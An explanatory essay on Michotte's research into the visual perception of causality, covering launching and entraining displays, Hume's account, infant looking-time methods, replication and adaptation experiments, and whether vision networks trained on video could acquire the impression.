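# Whether Causal Perception Can Be Learned by Vision Systems or Must Be Built In

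## What it means to see one thing cause another

Causal perception is the immediate visual impression that one event makes another happen. It differs from a reasoned judgement, such as a mechanic's conclusion that a worn belt is causing a noise. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte (1881–1965) studied the impression experimentally in a 1946 book, published in English in 1963 as *The Perception of Causality*. He believed people are born with the mechanism that produces the impression, while other psychologists think people learn it from experience. Engineers can now train computer vision systems on large amounts of video, which gives both sides a new way to investigate how much learning alone can achieve.

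### The launching display

In Michotte's best-known display, a red square sits still on a plain background. A black square approaches at a steady speed, touches the red one and stops. The red square moves off at once, in the same direction and at the same speed.

Although the display contains only two moving squares, Michotte's observers said they "see object A bump into object B, and send it off", as quoted in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality* (White, 2025). Michotte called this the launching effect. If the black square keeps going after contact and the two travel on together, the black one seems to push or carry the red one, which Michotte called entraining. A pause at the moment of contact, or a gap between the squares, weakens or removes the impression of launching, even though one movement still follows the other.

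The observers knew that there was no real collision. Michotte produced the movements with patterns on a rotating disc, partly hidden from view, so the "objects" were only marks on paper. Saxe and Carey (2006) point out in *The perception of causality in infancy* that this knowledge did not reduce the impression. In that respect launching resembles a visual illusion, which persists after the viewer has learned how it works.

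The evidence has weaknesses. In many of the experiments the only observers were Michotte and perhaps two experienced colleagues, and Michotte admitted that newcomers do not always report launching at first, which he attributed to the strangeness of the laboratory. Observers' reports are also hard to take at face value. Butterfill (2009), in *Seeing Causes and Hearing Gestures*, notes that people shown a film of moving triangles readily say they see one triangle intimidating another. Few would conclude that people visually perceive intimidation the way they perceive shape.

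The impression is also a poor guide to mechanics. Under Newton's third law, two colliding objects exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so the red square stops the black one just as much as the black square moves the red one. But observers almost never report that the red square stops the black one. They see causation running only from the square that arrives to the square that leaves.

### Hume's claim and Michotte's reply

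Two centuries before Michotte, the Scottish philosopher David Hume used almost the same event to argue that nobody sees causation at all. In *An Abstract of a Book lately Published*, he asks the reader to watch one billiard ball strike another. He observes that the balls touch, that the first motion comes before the second, and that further trials with similar balls always turn out the same way. Beyond this, he "can find nothing farther". He then imagines Adam, newly created with full powers of reason and no experience. Adam could not work out from the first ball's approach that the second would move. He would have to see it happen several times before he expected it.

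In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, Hume argues that the idea of a causal link comes from habit. The tenth collision between two balls contains nothing that was missing from the first, but repetition has changed the observer. Seeing the first ball now makes the observer think of the second one moving, and the observer feels this transition as a connection between the two events. No connection is visible in the events themselves, which "seem conjoined, but never connected".

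Michotte argued that people see some causal links directly. He held that the causal impression in a launch is as clear as an impression of shape or movement, and that people can get the idea of cause from it just as they get the idea of shape from seeing shapes. Wagemans, van Lier and Scholl (2006), in *Introduction to Michotte’s heritage in perception and cognition research*, report his view that Hume was unaware that such impressions exist. Michotte thought Hume would have revised his account of where the popular idea of causality comes from if he had been able to run the experiment.

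That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Michotte himself wrote, as Butterfill reports, that the experiments would probably not have changed Hume's philosophical position. Saxe and Carey explain why by separating two problems. The first is what justifies believing that events in the world really are causally connected. The second is psychological, and concerns which structures in the mind lead people to represent some events as causally connected. Squares on a screen don't push anything, so even a vivid impression of pushing bears only on the psychological problem.

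Saxe and Carey say that most commentators read Hume differently than Michotte did. These commentators think Hume believed that a causal sense is innate and that the mind projects causality onto the world. Michotte attacked the position that people build the idea of cause out of sensations and their relations in space and time. Whether or not Hume held that position, it competes with Michotte's and has modern defenders, including the infant researcher Leslie Cohen.

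Michotte's data could not show whether causal perception is learned or built in. He had only verbal reports from adults, and he wrote that experiments with children had not got past the planning stage. Adults who see a launch at once, without reasoning, could have learned to do so from decades of watching things collide.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Michotte's theory holds that people perceive causality, that this capacity is innate, and that a mechanism specific to causal events produces it. Each claim has an alternative. People might infer causes from what they see, even if they do so quickly. They might perceive causes but have to learn to do so. And the impression of causality might come from a more general mechanism, such as one that picks up physical regularities.

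The claims are easy to confuse, partly because of the idea of a mental module, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made prominent in 1983. Fodor described a module as fast, automatic, specialised and unaffected by what the person believes, and he also stipulated that it is innate. The perception of launching fits much of this description, so it is easy to assume that it fits the rest, including innateness. Butterfill (2007), in *What Are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, notes that some theorists assume modules must be innate, while others treat innateness as a separate matter.

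Reading shows that a capacity can be perceptual and automatic and yet learned. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. They are slower when the word BLUE appears in red ink than when the word DOG does. *What Klein's "Semantic Gradient" Does and Does Not Really Show* takes this as a sign that they read the word automatically, even though reading it only hinders them. *Automaticity revisited*, however, questions whether print always activates a word's meaning. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned the brains of ten six-year-olds six or seven times, starting before their first year of school. As the children learned to read, small patches of visual cortex began to respond specifically to written words, where literate adults have a region for them. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading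 instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, randomly assigned five-year-olds to two weeks of lessons in either letters or spoken language. The two courses had different effects on this region's response to words relative to pictures of cars, though two weeks of letter lessons were not enough to make the region selective for words.

So even very good evidence that launching is a product of vision does not settle whether it is learned or innate. A capacity could also be innate without being perceptual. Saxe and Carey describe a family of theories on which the mind infers causes from statistics, by tracking how the probability of one event depends on another. The events can be of any kind, from a collision to an illness after a meal, and the visual system does not make the inference. Yet proponents of these theories hold that the capacity to treat such dependencies as causal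 is unlearned.

Whether a capacity is innate is also a separate question from whether it is specialised. Khalidi (2001), in *Innateness and Domain Specificity*, counts a capacity as more innate the less it needs from the environment to develop. On that definition, a disposition to use certain rules of inference could be innate yet completely general, because the rules apply to any subject matter. The brain's response to written words, by contrast, is specialised but learned.

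A perceptual effect also need not have a mechanism of its own. Wagemans and colleagues discuss the proposal that vision treats striking coincidences as non-accidental. In a launch, one square arrives at the exact moment the other departs, and the impression of causality may be how vision explains this coincidence. If so, people really would see causality, but through a principle that vision also applies elsewhere. The statistical theories, by contrast, describe a mechanism that is dedicated to causes and works by inference.

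### How researchers question infants

Infants cannot describe what they see, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a habituation experiment, an infant watches one event over and over until it looks for less time. The experimenter then changes something about the event. If the infant looks longer again, it has noticed the change. By about four months of age, infants who have grown used to a launch look longer when a pause or a gap appears in it.

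The violation-of-expectation method instead compares how long infants look at a possible event and an impossible one. An infant might see a ball roll behind a screen and a second object then move off as though the ball had struck it. The path between them is either clear or blocked by a barrier. Longer looking when the path is blocked suggests that the infant expected contact to be necessary.

Neither method directly measures a causal impression. Saxe and Carey caution that an infant who notices a gap is sensitive to contact but may not represent it as a cause. Looking times also don't show where the infant's expectations come from. Many developmental psychologists attribute the earliest ones to core knowledge, a proposed set of innate systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. On a learning account, infants could instead acquire them by watching the world for a few months.

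### How a network learns from video

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, counting some more heavily than others, and passes on a result. The weights, which set how heavily each number counts, typically start at random. Training means running the network on examples, measuring how far its output falls from a target, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the weights reflect whatever regularities in the examples helped reduce the error.

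The training target can come from people, who might label thousands of clips "collision" or "no collision". In self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, the training program hides part of the input, such as a patch of the picture or the last second of a clip, and the network predicts it from the rest. If the program hides everything after the moment of contact in a billiard shot, the network faces the same problem that Hume gave Adam. Before training, when its weights are random, it will fail. After training on enough collisions it may succeed, and it will then have something close to the habit Hume described, of anticipating an event after seeing many similar cases.

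Researchers can adapt the infant tests for a trained network by showing it videos of a possible and an impossible event and comparing its prediction errors. The size of the error on each video, often called a surprise score, stands in for looking time.

### What a network can and cannot show

Networks matter to this dispute because part of it is about what is possible to learn. Saxe and Carey accept, as a point of logic, that nobody can learn about causes without already being able to represent some experiences causally. Experiments on children can hardly test this claim, since no one can list what an infant's brain contained at birth or everything the infant has seen since. A network's designers choose what it contains before training and can record every clip it sees.

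Suppose a network with no component designed to detect causes, trained only on ordinary video, learned to distinguish launches from near-copies with a pause or a gap, as people do. This would show that learning is sufficient for at least that much of causal perception. It would count against the claim that the capacity must be built in, but it would not show that infants learn it in the same way. Robots can learn to walk by trial and error, for example, even though foals can stand within hours of birth. The network may also have been trained on far more video than an infant could see, and its weights adjusted by a procedure unlike anything in the brain.

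A network's failure to acquire the causal impression is even weaker evidence, because a different design or footage with more collisions might have led to success. Watching may also be the wrong kind of experience altogether. The French philosopher Maine de Biran held that a being who had never made an effort could see one ball follow another but could not conceive of a cause, and a network trained on video has never pushed anything. Failures would begin to support the nativist view if they persisted across many designs and richer data, particularly if adding a built-in component corrected them.

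It is hard to tell whether a vision system has learned causal perception, because causal perception is an impression, and tests of a network can show at most that something inside it plays the same role. Good prediction is not enough, since night always follows day but nobody sees day cause night. Learning accurate physics may even make a network's responses less like human perception. In Michotte's entraining display, a black square and a red square travel on together without slowing down. White notes that this could happen only if the red square had no mass and the black one stuck to it, yet people see an ordinary push. A network that had learned the mechanics of real collisions should give the display a high surprise score.

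## The displays: launching, entraining, the tool effect and their limits

Launching is one of several displays in which a few plain shapes give an impression of causality. The displays differ in what each shape does before, during and after contact. In the table, A is the object that moves first and B is the object it seems to affect.

| Display | Before contact | At contact | After contact | Usual impression |
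|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching | A moves towards B, which is still | A stops | B moves off at once, at A's speed or slower | A makes B go by hitting it |
| Entraining | A moves towards B, which is still | A keeps going | A and B travel on together | A pushes or carries B |
| Tool effect | A moves towards C, a still object that touches B | A strikes C | B moves off | A moves B by means of C |
| Triggering | A moves towards B, which is still | A stops | B leaves much faster than A arrived | A sets B off, but B's motion seems partly its own |
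| Expulsion | A and B are already touching | No collision occurs | B leaves A | A throws B out |
| Bursting | A moves towards B | A touches B | B breaks into pieces that fly outwards | B bursts because A touched it |
| Pulling | A moves towards B and crosses it | A's rear edge reaches B | B follows directly behind A at the same speed | A tows B |
| Passing | A moves towards B | A seems to slide over B | One object continues on the far side | A went past, and B did little or nothing |

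According to Saxe and Carey, Michotte traced launching, entraining and expulsion to a single innate mechanism. *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022) says this mechanism picks out events in which a collision completely determines how an object moves. Triggering doesn't fit that description well, because B seems to supply some of its own motion. In Michotte's account, it doesn't matter whether A looks alive, and Kominsky notes that adults see entraining as causal even when A is not clearly an animal or a person.

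Researchers have studied the tool effect through people's memory for position. When a moving object vanishes, people tend to remember it as further along its path than it was. Hubbard and Favretto (2003), in *Naïve impetus and Michotte's "tool effect"*, found that this error shrank for object B in tool-effect displays. In their view, observers treat B as carrying an impetus that A passes to it through C and that fades as B travels. The measure doesn't depend on anyone's choice of causal words, but it is indirect, because impetus is the researchers' explanation of a memory error and other explanations may be possible.

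### One launch in numbers

In a 2025 replication of Michotte, White ran 14 experiments, eight on launching and six on entraining, and registered the methods and predictions in advance. The observers were 100 first-year psychology students at Cardiff University, in two groups of 50, who had not been taught Michotte's work. In 12 of the experiments they rated how far they agreed with statements such as "The black square made the red square move by bumping into it". In the other two they chose the description that best fitted what they saw. Average ratings ran from 0.2 to 9.5 on a scale with a midpoint of about 5.

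In White's standard display, each square is 12.4 mm wide and looks about as wide as the full moon from the viewing distance of 1.5 metres. The squares move at 124 mm per second on a screen that shows 60 frames per second, so a moving square jumps about 2.1 mm from one frame to the next. If the black square starts with its front edge 124 mm from the red one, it reaches the red square after one second, or 60 frames. One frame shows the two edges touching. In the next frame, 16.7 milliseconds (ms) later, the black square has not moved and the red square is 2.1 mm further on. Observers gave this display an average launching rating of 8.5.

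When both squares stayed still at contact for one extra frame, the ratings did not reliably change. Two extra frames (33 ms) lowered the average launching rating to 7.9, and at 100 ms it was 5.2. By then observers agreed more strongly with a statement that the red square had briefly stuck to the black one before moving off. Michotte had reported the same "delayed launching" at about 100 ms, and had reported that by 154 ms launching disappeared and the two movements seemed unrelated. But even with a pause of 200 ms, White's observers rated launching at 4.7 and independent movement at only 2.7. At the longest pauses, they may no longer have seen a launch but inferred that the black square was responsible.

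A gap between the squares lowered ratings of launching more than a pause did. When the black square stopped 3.1 mm short, a quarter of its own width, the average rating was 6.1. It fell to 4.0 for a gap of one full width and to 2.8 for a gap of 90 mm. Faster movement raised ratings slightly, as Michotte had claimed. These ratings are not strictly comparable with those for pauses, because White left the words "by bumping into it" out of the statement. Wording seems to matter a great deal. Earlier experimenters who asked about a hit or a real collision got lower ratings with gaps of only 2 mm, perhaps because their observers were reporting that the objects hadn't touched.

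Observers may also see contact where there is none. White (2017), in *Perceptual impressions of causality are affected by common fate*, showed students a disc that stopped between the middle two of four squares in a column, without touching any of them. The four squares then moved off together, and the students had a strong impression that the disc made them move. White argues that vision treated the squares as the visible parts of one larger object, which the disc had struck. The impression weakened when he changed the display so that the squares grouped less well.

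Some changes of direction hardly affect launching. In the 2025 replication, it survived when the black square bounced back to its starting point after contact (7.9), although Michotte had reported that this destroyed it, and when the red square first approached the black one and reversed at contact (8.1). Shifting the path weakened launching more. White had a black disc travel along a line parallel to the red disc's path and stop directly above or below the red disc, just touching it. The red disc then moved off in the same direction. Only 16 of 50 observers chose launching as the best description, while 22 chose triggering and 12 chose independent movement. Expectations about the path may also affect causal judgements. Eicke-Kanani, Tatai and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive visual uncertainty around moving trajectories influences causality judgments in launching displays*, found that these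 judgements depend on how uncertain observers are about where the moving object is going.

When objects are very thin, observers tend to see one pass the other instead of launching it. With two black bars 0.62 mm wide, observers rated passing at 6.4 and launching at 3.8. Launching clearly dominated at widths of about 2.5 mm and above. The thinnest bars jumped by more than their own width in each frame, so the display might have hidden the transfer of motion from one bar to the other. But halving the speed also halved the jumps and did not change the ratings, which counts against that explanation.

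The impression of launching can disappear even when the launch itself stays the same. In one display, five squares in a row started moving one after another, and the red square, the last in the row, started just as the black square reached it. The launching rating fell from 8.6 to 2.9. It fell to 3.8 when the red square had been moving back and forth before contact, and to 4.2 when a third square crossed the scene. The impression must therefore depend on more than the two objects and their moment of contact.

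### How well Michotte's claims held up

White tested 18 predictions, most of them from Michotte's reports. The results supported six, partly supported six and did not support the other six. Michotte was broadly right about gaps, displaced paths, thin objects and distracting movement.

Michotte seems to have been wrong about how gaze affects these impressions. He reported that several of them changed when observers fixed their gaze on the point of contact or on one particular object, but White found no reliable effect of gaze in any experiment that varied it. However, White did not use an eye tracker, so some observers may not have looked where he asked them to.

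Michotte also claimed that launching could occur when the black square caught up with a red square that was already moving away, even if the red square did not speed up at contact. White's observers gave an average launching rating of 6.7 when the red square doubled its speed, and about 2 when it kept the same speed or slowed down.

The evidence also counts against Michotte's claim that entraining hardly depends on a change of speed. When the black square arrived at 62 mm per second and the pair left at 186, 31 of 50 observers chose the description in which the red square pulled the black one, and only 16 said that the black square pushed or carried the red one. Pulling was also prominent in a set of displays where the objects could overlap. White concludes that researchers have focused too much on launching, and that entraining may be the stronger impression. At a gap of 90 mm, for example,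 entraining still averaged 4.1, compared with 2.7 for launching.

Observers disagreed a good deal, which the averages do not show. In a standard entraining display, with no change of speed, 39 of the 50 observers saw the black square push or carry the red one. Ten saw the reverse, with the red square pulling the black one, and one saw neither. Each observer saw each display only once, so we cannot tell from White's data whether the differences between people were lasting or momentary.

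### How fast B can leave

Michotte placed the boundary between launching and triggering at the point where B becomes noticeably faster than A. Kominsky, Strickland and colleagues (2017), in *Categories and constraints in causal perception*, tested whether the visual system itself distinguishes the two. Observers saw three pairs of discs side by side and had to find, as quickly as possible, the pair in which one disc moved three times as fast as the other. In the other two pairs, both discs moved at the same speed.

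Observers took an average of 4.1 seconds when B was the faster disc and 4.9 seconds when A was. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters added a 300 ms pause at contact or moved the discs onto different lines. A faster B therefore seemed to stand out because the event looked like a collision. A further control, in which one disc slid across the other, was inconclusive because its results did not differ reliably from those for the collisions or the other controls.

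The samples were small. The researchers excluded 32 of the 85 people they recruited, mostly for picking the wrong pair too often, which left only 13 in the collision condition. But an online follow-up found the same advantage. It also had people do the reverse task, finding one same-speed collision alongside two with unequal speeds. They were right 86% of the time when B was faster in the other two pairs, and 77% when A was. One would expect this difference if triggering looks like a different kind of event from launching, while a launch with a slow B looks like an ordinary launch.

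The experimenters then measured how well people can detect a difference in speed, using d′ (d-prime), a score on which zero means guessing. Observers scored 0.5 when one disc was 1.5 times as fast as the other, 0.9 at twice the speed and 1.2 at 2.25 times. They did little better at three times the speed. Kominsky and colleagues conclude that the boundary between launching and triggering depends mainly on when people can notice that B is faster, and that it is probably not sharp. In an older experiment with smaller, faster objects, people reported triggering more than three times as often when B moved at twice A's speed as when the speeds were equal.

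They compared this boundary with a limit from Newtonian mechanics. Suppose A, with mass m_A, hits a resting object B, with mass m_B, head-on at speed v. With no outside forces, B leaves at a speed of

(1 + e) × m_A / (m_A + m_B) × v

where e measures how bouncy the collision is, from 0 for lumps of clay to 1 for a perfect bounce. Even with a perfect bounce and an enormously heavy A, B's speed can only approach 2v. A collision alone can therefore never send B off at more than twice A's speed. The perceptual boundary lies near this limit but does not match it exactly.

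However, such a heavy A would keep moving after the collision, and in these displays A stops. The same mechanics implies that A stops only if m_A = e × m_B, and B's speed is then e × v. So when A stops, B can't leave faster than A arrived unless there is another source of energy, such as a motor or a muscle. Michotte's rule that B must not be noticeably faster therefore fits the physics better than the comparison with a factor of two suggests. B can, however, leave more slowly than A arrived. For example, if a ball hits another three times as heavy, with e equal to one third, the first ball stops and the second moves off at a third of the first ball's original speed.

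White's replication offers weak evidence that observers allow for mass. In two displays, A kept moving after contact and B left 1.5 times as fast. When A was 15 times as wide as B, ratings averaged 8.7 for launching and 1.2 for independent movement. When the sizes were swapped, they averaged 6.5 and 5.1. This fits real collisions, in which a huge object can knock a small one ahead without slowing much, but a small object can't do this to a huge one. However, in ordinary launches, launching ratings did not differ reliably across squares from 2.5 to 93 mm wide, and White regards the differences between the two sets of displays as minor.

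### Launches that look real

If the impression draws on experience of real collisions, a more realistic display might strengthen it. *Phenomenal Causality and Sensory Realism* (Meding, Bruijns et al., 2020) compared three kinds of launch. The first used plain discs. The second showed photorealistic billiard balls rolling on a wooden floor, with the same artificial timing as the discs. The third also gave the balls realistic motion, modelled on high-speed recordings, so that the first ball did not stop dead and the second slid briefly before it rolled. Nine observers each rated 800 events, with pauses of up to 400 ms at contact, on a scale from 1 to 9.

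Realistic appearance alone lowered the ratings by about 0.4 points compared with the plain discs, while realistic appearance and motion together raised them by about 1.5 points. Lifelike balls with artificial motion and no pause looked only about as causal as fully realistic ones with a noticeable pause of 100 ms. Showing the balls in stereoscopic 3D made no difference. Most observers ranked the events similarly, which matters more here than the small sample because each observer judged every kind of event many times.

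Meding and colleagues suggest that observers expect lifelike motion from a lifelike ball but not from plain discs, and that the causal impression weakens when the ball's motion doesn't match its appearance. This fits the idea that people bring knowledge of real collisions to the display, but it does not show that the knowledge shapes what they see. Observers rated how probable it was that a visible event had just caused the movement, and they could have made that judgement using what they know about billiards.

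### Michotte's explanation

Michotte thought that people see a launch when they see one movement extend from one object to another. He called this "ampliation". The red square changes place, but the movement that carries it still seems to belong to the black square. In his view, seeing the black square's movement carry the red square along is seeing the black square make it move.

He took the conditions for this from Gestalt psychology, a school that studied how vision groups separate elements into wholes. In launching, the grouping depends on good continuation, meaning that B takes up A's speed and direction with no break in time or space. In entraining, it depends on common fate, the tendency to group things that move together. The theory explains why pauses, gaps and displaced paths weaken launching. It can also explain triggering, since a much faster B no longer seems to continue A's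 movement.

Michotte supported the theory with a display in which a single square crossed the screen, pausing halfway. He reported that the movement seemed to break in two at about the same length of pause that destroyed the impression of launching. White found no such match in a much larger sample. A pause of a single frame cut the rating for continuous movement from 9.5 to 4.2, while launching stayed at 8.9 with the same pause. With a 50 ms pause, the ratings were 1.3 for continuous movement and 7.5 for launching. People evidently see a launch across a break they would easily notice in the movement of one object. The two sets of ratings came from different observers and used different statements, and a pause may be easier to spot in an object the eye is already following. Even so, the results count against Michotte's argument, which relied on a close match.

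The displays with distracting movement create another difficulty. When the red square is the last of five to set off, most of the causal impression disappears, even though the red square still takes up the black square's speed and direction at once. A defender of Michotte could reply that the red square now seems to continue the pattern set by its neighbours. That may be right, but the theory would then need a rule for which grouping takes precedence. Pulling is a problem for the account of entraining. Two squares that travel together share a common fate whether the rear one seems to push or the front one seems to pull, so common fate can explain why they look connected but not which one seems responsible.

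White argues that the distracting movements also count against an innate module for launching, because such a module should respond whenever its triggering pattern is present. This is a good objection to a simple detector that registers only two objects and their contact, but it is weaker against innateness in general, because a built-in mechanism, like a learned one, could take the movement of the whole scene into account.

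He also doubts that evolution would have equipped people to see causation in displays that resemble billiard balls on a smooth table, because such scenes hardly existed when human vision evolved. But an innate mechanism can respond to things it did not evolve for. Newly hatched herring gulls, for example, peck at a painted stick much as they peck at a parent's bill.

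## Whether causality is perceived or judged

An observer who rates a launch as highly causal may be reporting how it looked, or may have noticed that one square arrived just as the other left and concluded that the first made the other move. Ratings alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

There is some evidence that the cause people see can differ from the cause they judge to be real. Ohl and Rolfs (2025), in *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction*, describe a 1992 experiment by Schlottmann and Shanks in which a colour change always accompanied the second disc's movement, while the first disc's arrival only sometimes did. When asked for a considered judgement, observers named the colour change as the true cause, but they still reported seeing the first disc make the second one move. A sceptic could reply that the answers differed only because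 the questions did. Psychologists have therefore looked for evidence that depends less on how people interpret a question about causes, and the most influential has come from visual adaptation.

### The argument from adaptation

Adaptation is a change in what people see after long exposure to a stimulus. For example, people who stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it see the rocks drift upwards. Vision scientists take aftereffects like this as a sign that some part of the visual system is tuned to the feature people adapted to, in this case downward motion.

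The argument that people perceive causality runs as follows:

1. After long exposure to launches, people more often see an ambiguous event as passing.
2. This aftereffect is strongest for events that fall on the same part of the retina as the launches did.
3. Reasoning would not depend on where on the retina an event fell.
4. Therefore, vision itself processes launches.

*Visual Adaptation of the Perception of Causality* (Rolfs, Dambacher and Cavanagh, 2013) was the first paper to use adaptation to argue that causality is perceived rather than judged. Observers watched disc A move toward disc B and stop, after which B moved off. The amount by which A overlapped B when it stopped varied. People see A launch B when there is no overlap, and see A pass over B when the overlap is complete. At intermediate overlaps, the same event looks like a launch on some trials and a pass on others. After watching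 a long stream of clear launches, observers reported more passes among these ambiguous events, especially when the events fell on the part of the retina that had been exposed to the launches. In a Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin press release, Rolfs said that the result moves functions once credited to deduction "into the realm of basic perception".

Experimenters can separate a place on the retina from a place on the screen by moving the point that observers look at. In *Causal Perception(s)* (Kominsky and Wenig, 2025), an observer might begin by looking at a dot to the left of the screen's centre. For the exposure phase, the dot moves to the right of centre, and 400 launches appear in the middle of the screen, to the left of where the observer is looking. The dot then returns to its first position. Test events appear either to the left of the dot, which is a new part of the screen but falls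 on the exposed part of the retina, or in the middle of the screen, where the launches appeared but which now falls on a new part of the retina. An eye tracker checks that the observer keeps looking at the dot, and 16 more launches precede each test event to maintain the adaptation.

This comparison matters because of response bias. Someone who has just watched 400 perfect launches might become stricter about what counts as a launch and call borderline events passes without seeing them any differently. But a stricter standard should apply wherever an event appears on the screen. Kominsky and Wenig point out that, if anything, it should apply more strongly where the launches had appeared.

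The argument therefore depends on the difference between the two locations, which is small. After exposure to launches, the increase in "pass" reports was 7.3 percentage points larger on the exposed part of the retina than at the other location, among 20 observers (p = 0.041). Response bias might explain the smaller aftereffect at the other location. This result alone would be weak evidence, but Kominsky and Scholl (2020), in *Retinotopic adaptation reveals distinct categories of causal perception*, had already replicated the original finding, and at least three research groups have found the basic aftereffect.

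The later experiments also leave some doubt about how precisely the adaptation is tied to location. Kominsky and Wenig always placed the two test locations on opposite sides of the dot, so the adaptation may cover half the visual field rather than a small patch. They note that this would still count against reasoning as the explanation. Adaptation tied to location wouldn't mean that the retina itself detects launches, because much of the visual cortex preserves the retina's layout, including V5, which processes motion.

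### Whether adaptation to motion explains it

An observer watching a stream of launches sees hundreds of discs moving, stopping and starting, and adaptation to any of this might change how the test events look. Rolfs and colleagues therefore also exposed observers to "slip" events, in which A slides across B and stops at B's far edge, and B then moves off at once. A slip has the same number of objects, starts and stops as a launch, but people usually see two unrelated movements. Slips did not produce the aftereffect.

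Ohl and Rolfs used the same control to ask which features of a launch matter. In each of three experiments, eight observers judged 1,680 test events, with 320 exposure events at the start of each adaptation block. They measured the balance point, the amount of overlap at which an observer was equally likely to report a launch or a pass. A lower balance point means that an event needs less overlap to look like a pass. In the first experiment, all test events moved left or right, and the exposure events moved within 30 degrees of one of those directions.

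| Exposure | Balance point |
|---|---|
| None | 60% overlap |
| Launches in the same direction as the test event | 40% |
| Launches in the opposite direction | 55% |
| Slips in the same direction | 55% |
| Slips in the opposite direction | 61% |

Launches in the same direction had by far the largest effect, moving the balance point by 20 percentage points. Slips in that direction moved it by about 5 points, so adaptation to motion or a change in how people responded may explain part of the launch effect, but can't easily explain all of it.

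Launches at half or twice the speed of the test events lowered the balance point from 59% to 43%, exactly as much as launches at the same speed, so speed made no detectable difference. Colour had little or no effect, though with only eight observers the experiment could have missed a small one. After observers watched a red disc launch a green one, the balance point fell from 68% to 50% for identical test events, and to 55% when the colours were swapped but the direction stayed the same. When the test events moved in the opposite direction, the balance point stayed between 65% and 68%, whether or not the colours were swapped.

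The result for direction is surprising because earlier experiments found adaptation using launches in random directions. Equal exposure to upward and downward motion produces no waterfall illusion because the effects cancel out, but the effects of launches in opposite directions evidently don't. Ohl and Rolfs infer that vision has separate routines for launches in different directions, and that these adapt independently. Someone who had merely become bored with launches, or stricter about what counts as one, would have no obvious reason to treat leftward and rightward launches differently.

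### Launching and entraining adapt separately

Researchers have studied up to a dozen kinds of event under the heading of causal perception. Kominsky and Scholl observe in *Retinotopically specific visual adaptation reveals the structure of causal events in perception* that researchers have mostly distinguished these events by asking people what they saw, which may not reveal the categories that vision uses. Another way to compare them is to test for adaptation transfer, in which exposure to one kind of event changes how another kind looks. If transfer occurs, vision probably processes some feature that the two share.

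Kominsky and Scholl found that adapting to triggering, where B leaves much faster than A arrived, changes how people see the launch/pass test events, and that this effect depends on retinal location. Adapting to entraining, where A and B travel on together, does not have this effect. The process that adapts therefore cannot respond to causality in general. One explanation was that people infer causality in entraining rather than perceive it. Another was that vision has a separate process for entraining, which could not be detected with launch/pass events.

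Kominsky and Wenig first tested how far the launching category extends. They exposed each of four groups of 20 observers to a different event, either launching or one of three events that lacked something a launch contains. In the tool effect, A never touches B. In bursting, B breaks into nine small discs on contact. In the state change, B turns from black to white and doesn't move. All four events made people see more passes. The increase was larger on the exposed part of the retina by 9.9 percentage points for the tool effect, 7.3 for launching, 5.9 for the state change and 5.4 for bursting. The groups did not differ reliably, although a modest difference would have been hard to detect with only 20 people per group.

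Michotte's explanation of launching, that A's movement seems to extend to B, does not easily fit the state change. When B only changes colour, it has no movement that could seem to be an extension of A's. Yet viewing hundreds of these events affects the perception of launches about as much as viewing launches does. Either the process that adapts has little to do with what Michotte described, or his description is too narrow.

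Kominsky and Wenig used a new test for entraining, varying how long A travelled with B after contact, from not at all, which looks like a launch, to the whole of B's movement, which looks like a push. Observers called each event a "launch" or a "push". They reported more pushes after exposure to launches (a difference of 8.2 points between the two retinal locations) and more launches after exposure to entraining (5.5 points). Vision therefore seems to contain something that adapts to entraining itself, not just to the absence of launching.

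A disc that keeps moving might have been enough to cause the second effect. To check this, Kominsky and Wenig showed another 20 observers A moving alone along the same path, without B. This produced no reliable aftereffect, while entraining again produced one (6.7 points). The difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.046). The control also removed several things at once, including the contact and the start of B's movement, so it doesn't establish that the causal interaction itself caused the aftereffect. They acknowledge this, but consider those features less likely explanations than A's continuous movement, which they ruled out.

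These experiments left out many people who could not reliably tell launches from passes in events that lasted only a fifth of a second. In the experiment with four kinds of exposure, Kominsky and Wenig excluded 34 of the 114 people they recruited, nearly all for this reason.

### Launches reach awareness sooner

In adaptation experiments, observers have to describe what they see. Moors, Wagemans and de-Wit (2017), in *Causal events enter awareness faster than non-causal events*, avoided this by measuring how quickly events became visible. They showed a pattern of moving squares to one eye and a faint, repeating event to the other. At first the squares completely hid the event. Its contrast then increased until the observer noticed any part of a disc and pressed a key. The researchers never mentioned causes to the observers or asked about them.

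In the first experiment, 18 observers noticed launches after an average of 3.86 seconds and passes after 4.14 seconds. But launches contain a sudden stop and a sudden start, while passes look like one continuous movement, and this difference alone might have made launches easier to notice. Moors and colleagues therefore added a "pseudo-launch" in a second experiment with 17 new observers. Disc A moved past the side of B and stopped just beyond it, and B then set off. This had the same sharp stop and start as a launch, but A could not plausibly have made B move. Observers took 3.58 seconds to notice launches, 3.75 for pseudo-launches and 3.82 for passes.

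The comparison of launches with passes was convincing, but the most important comparison, between launches and pseudo-launches, was much weaker. The data were only about three times as likely if the two differed as if they did not. In pseudo-launches, A and B also moved along different lines, and vision might favour movement that continues along a single line, whether or not it looks causal. Simple visual properties certainly affected how soon events became visible. In the first experiment, horizontal events of all kinds became visible about 0.4 seconds sooner than vertical or diagonal ones, a larger difference than that between launches and passes.

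Moors and colleagues suggest that by this stage the visual system may have identified only a "proto-causal" pattern, which needs further processing before it counts as a representation of cause. The method can't show whether the difference arose before or after the discs reached awareness, but it does show that people respond differently to launches when they have no reason to think about causes.

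### What the adapted process might be detecting

The adaptation results show that vision is sensitive to something in launches that slips lack, but it is harder to establish that this is causality. Kominsky and Wenig discuss a simpler candidate, that A stops when it first reaches another object. This happens in launching, triggering, the tool effect, bursting and state changes, but not in slips, where A stops only after crossing B, or in entraining.

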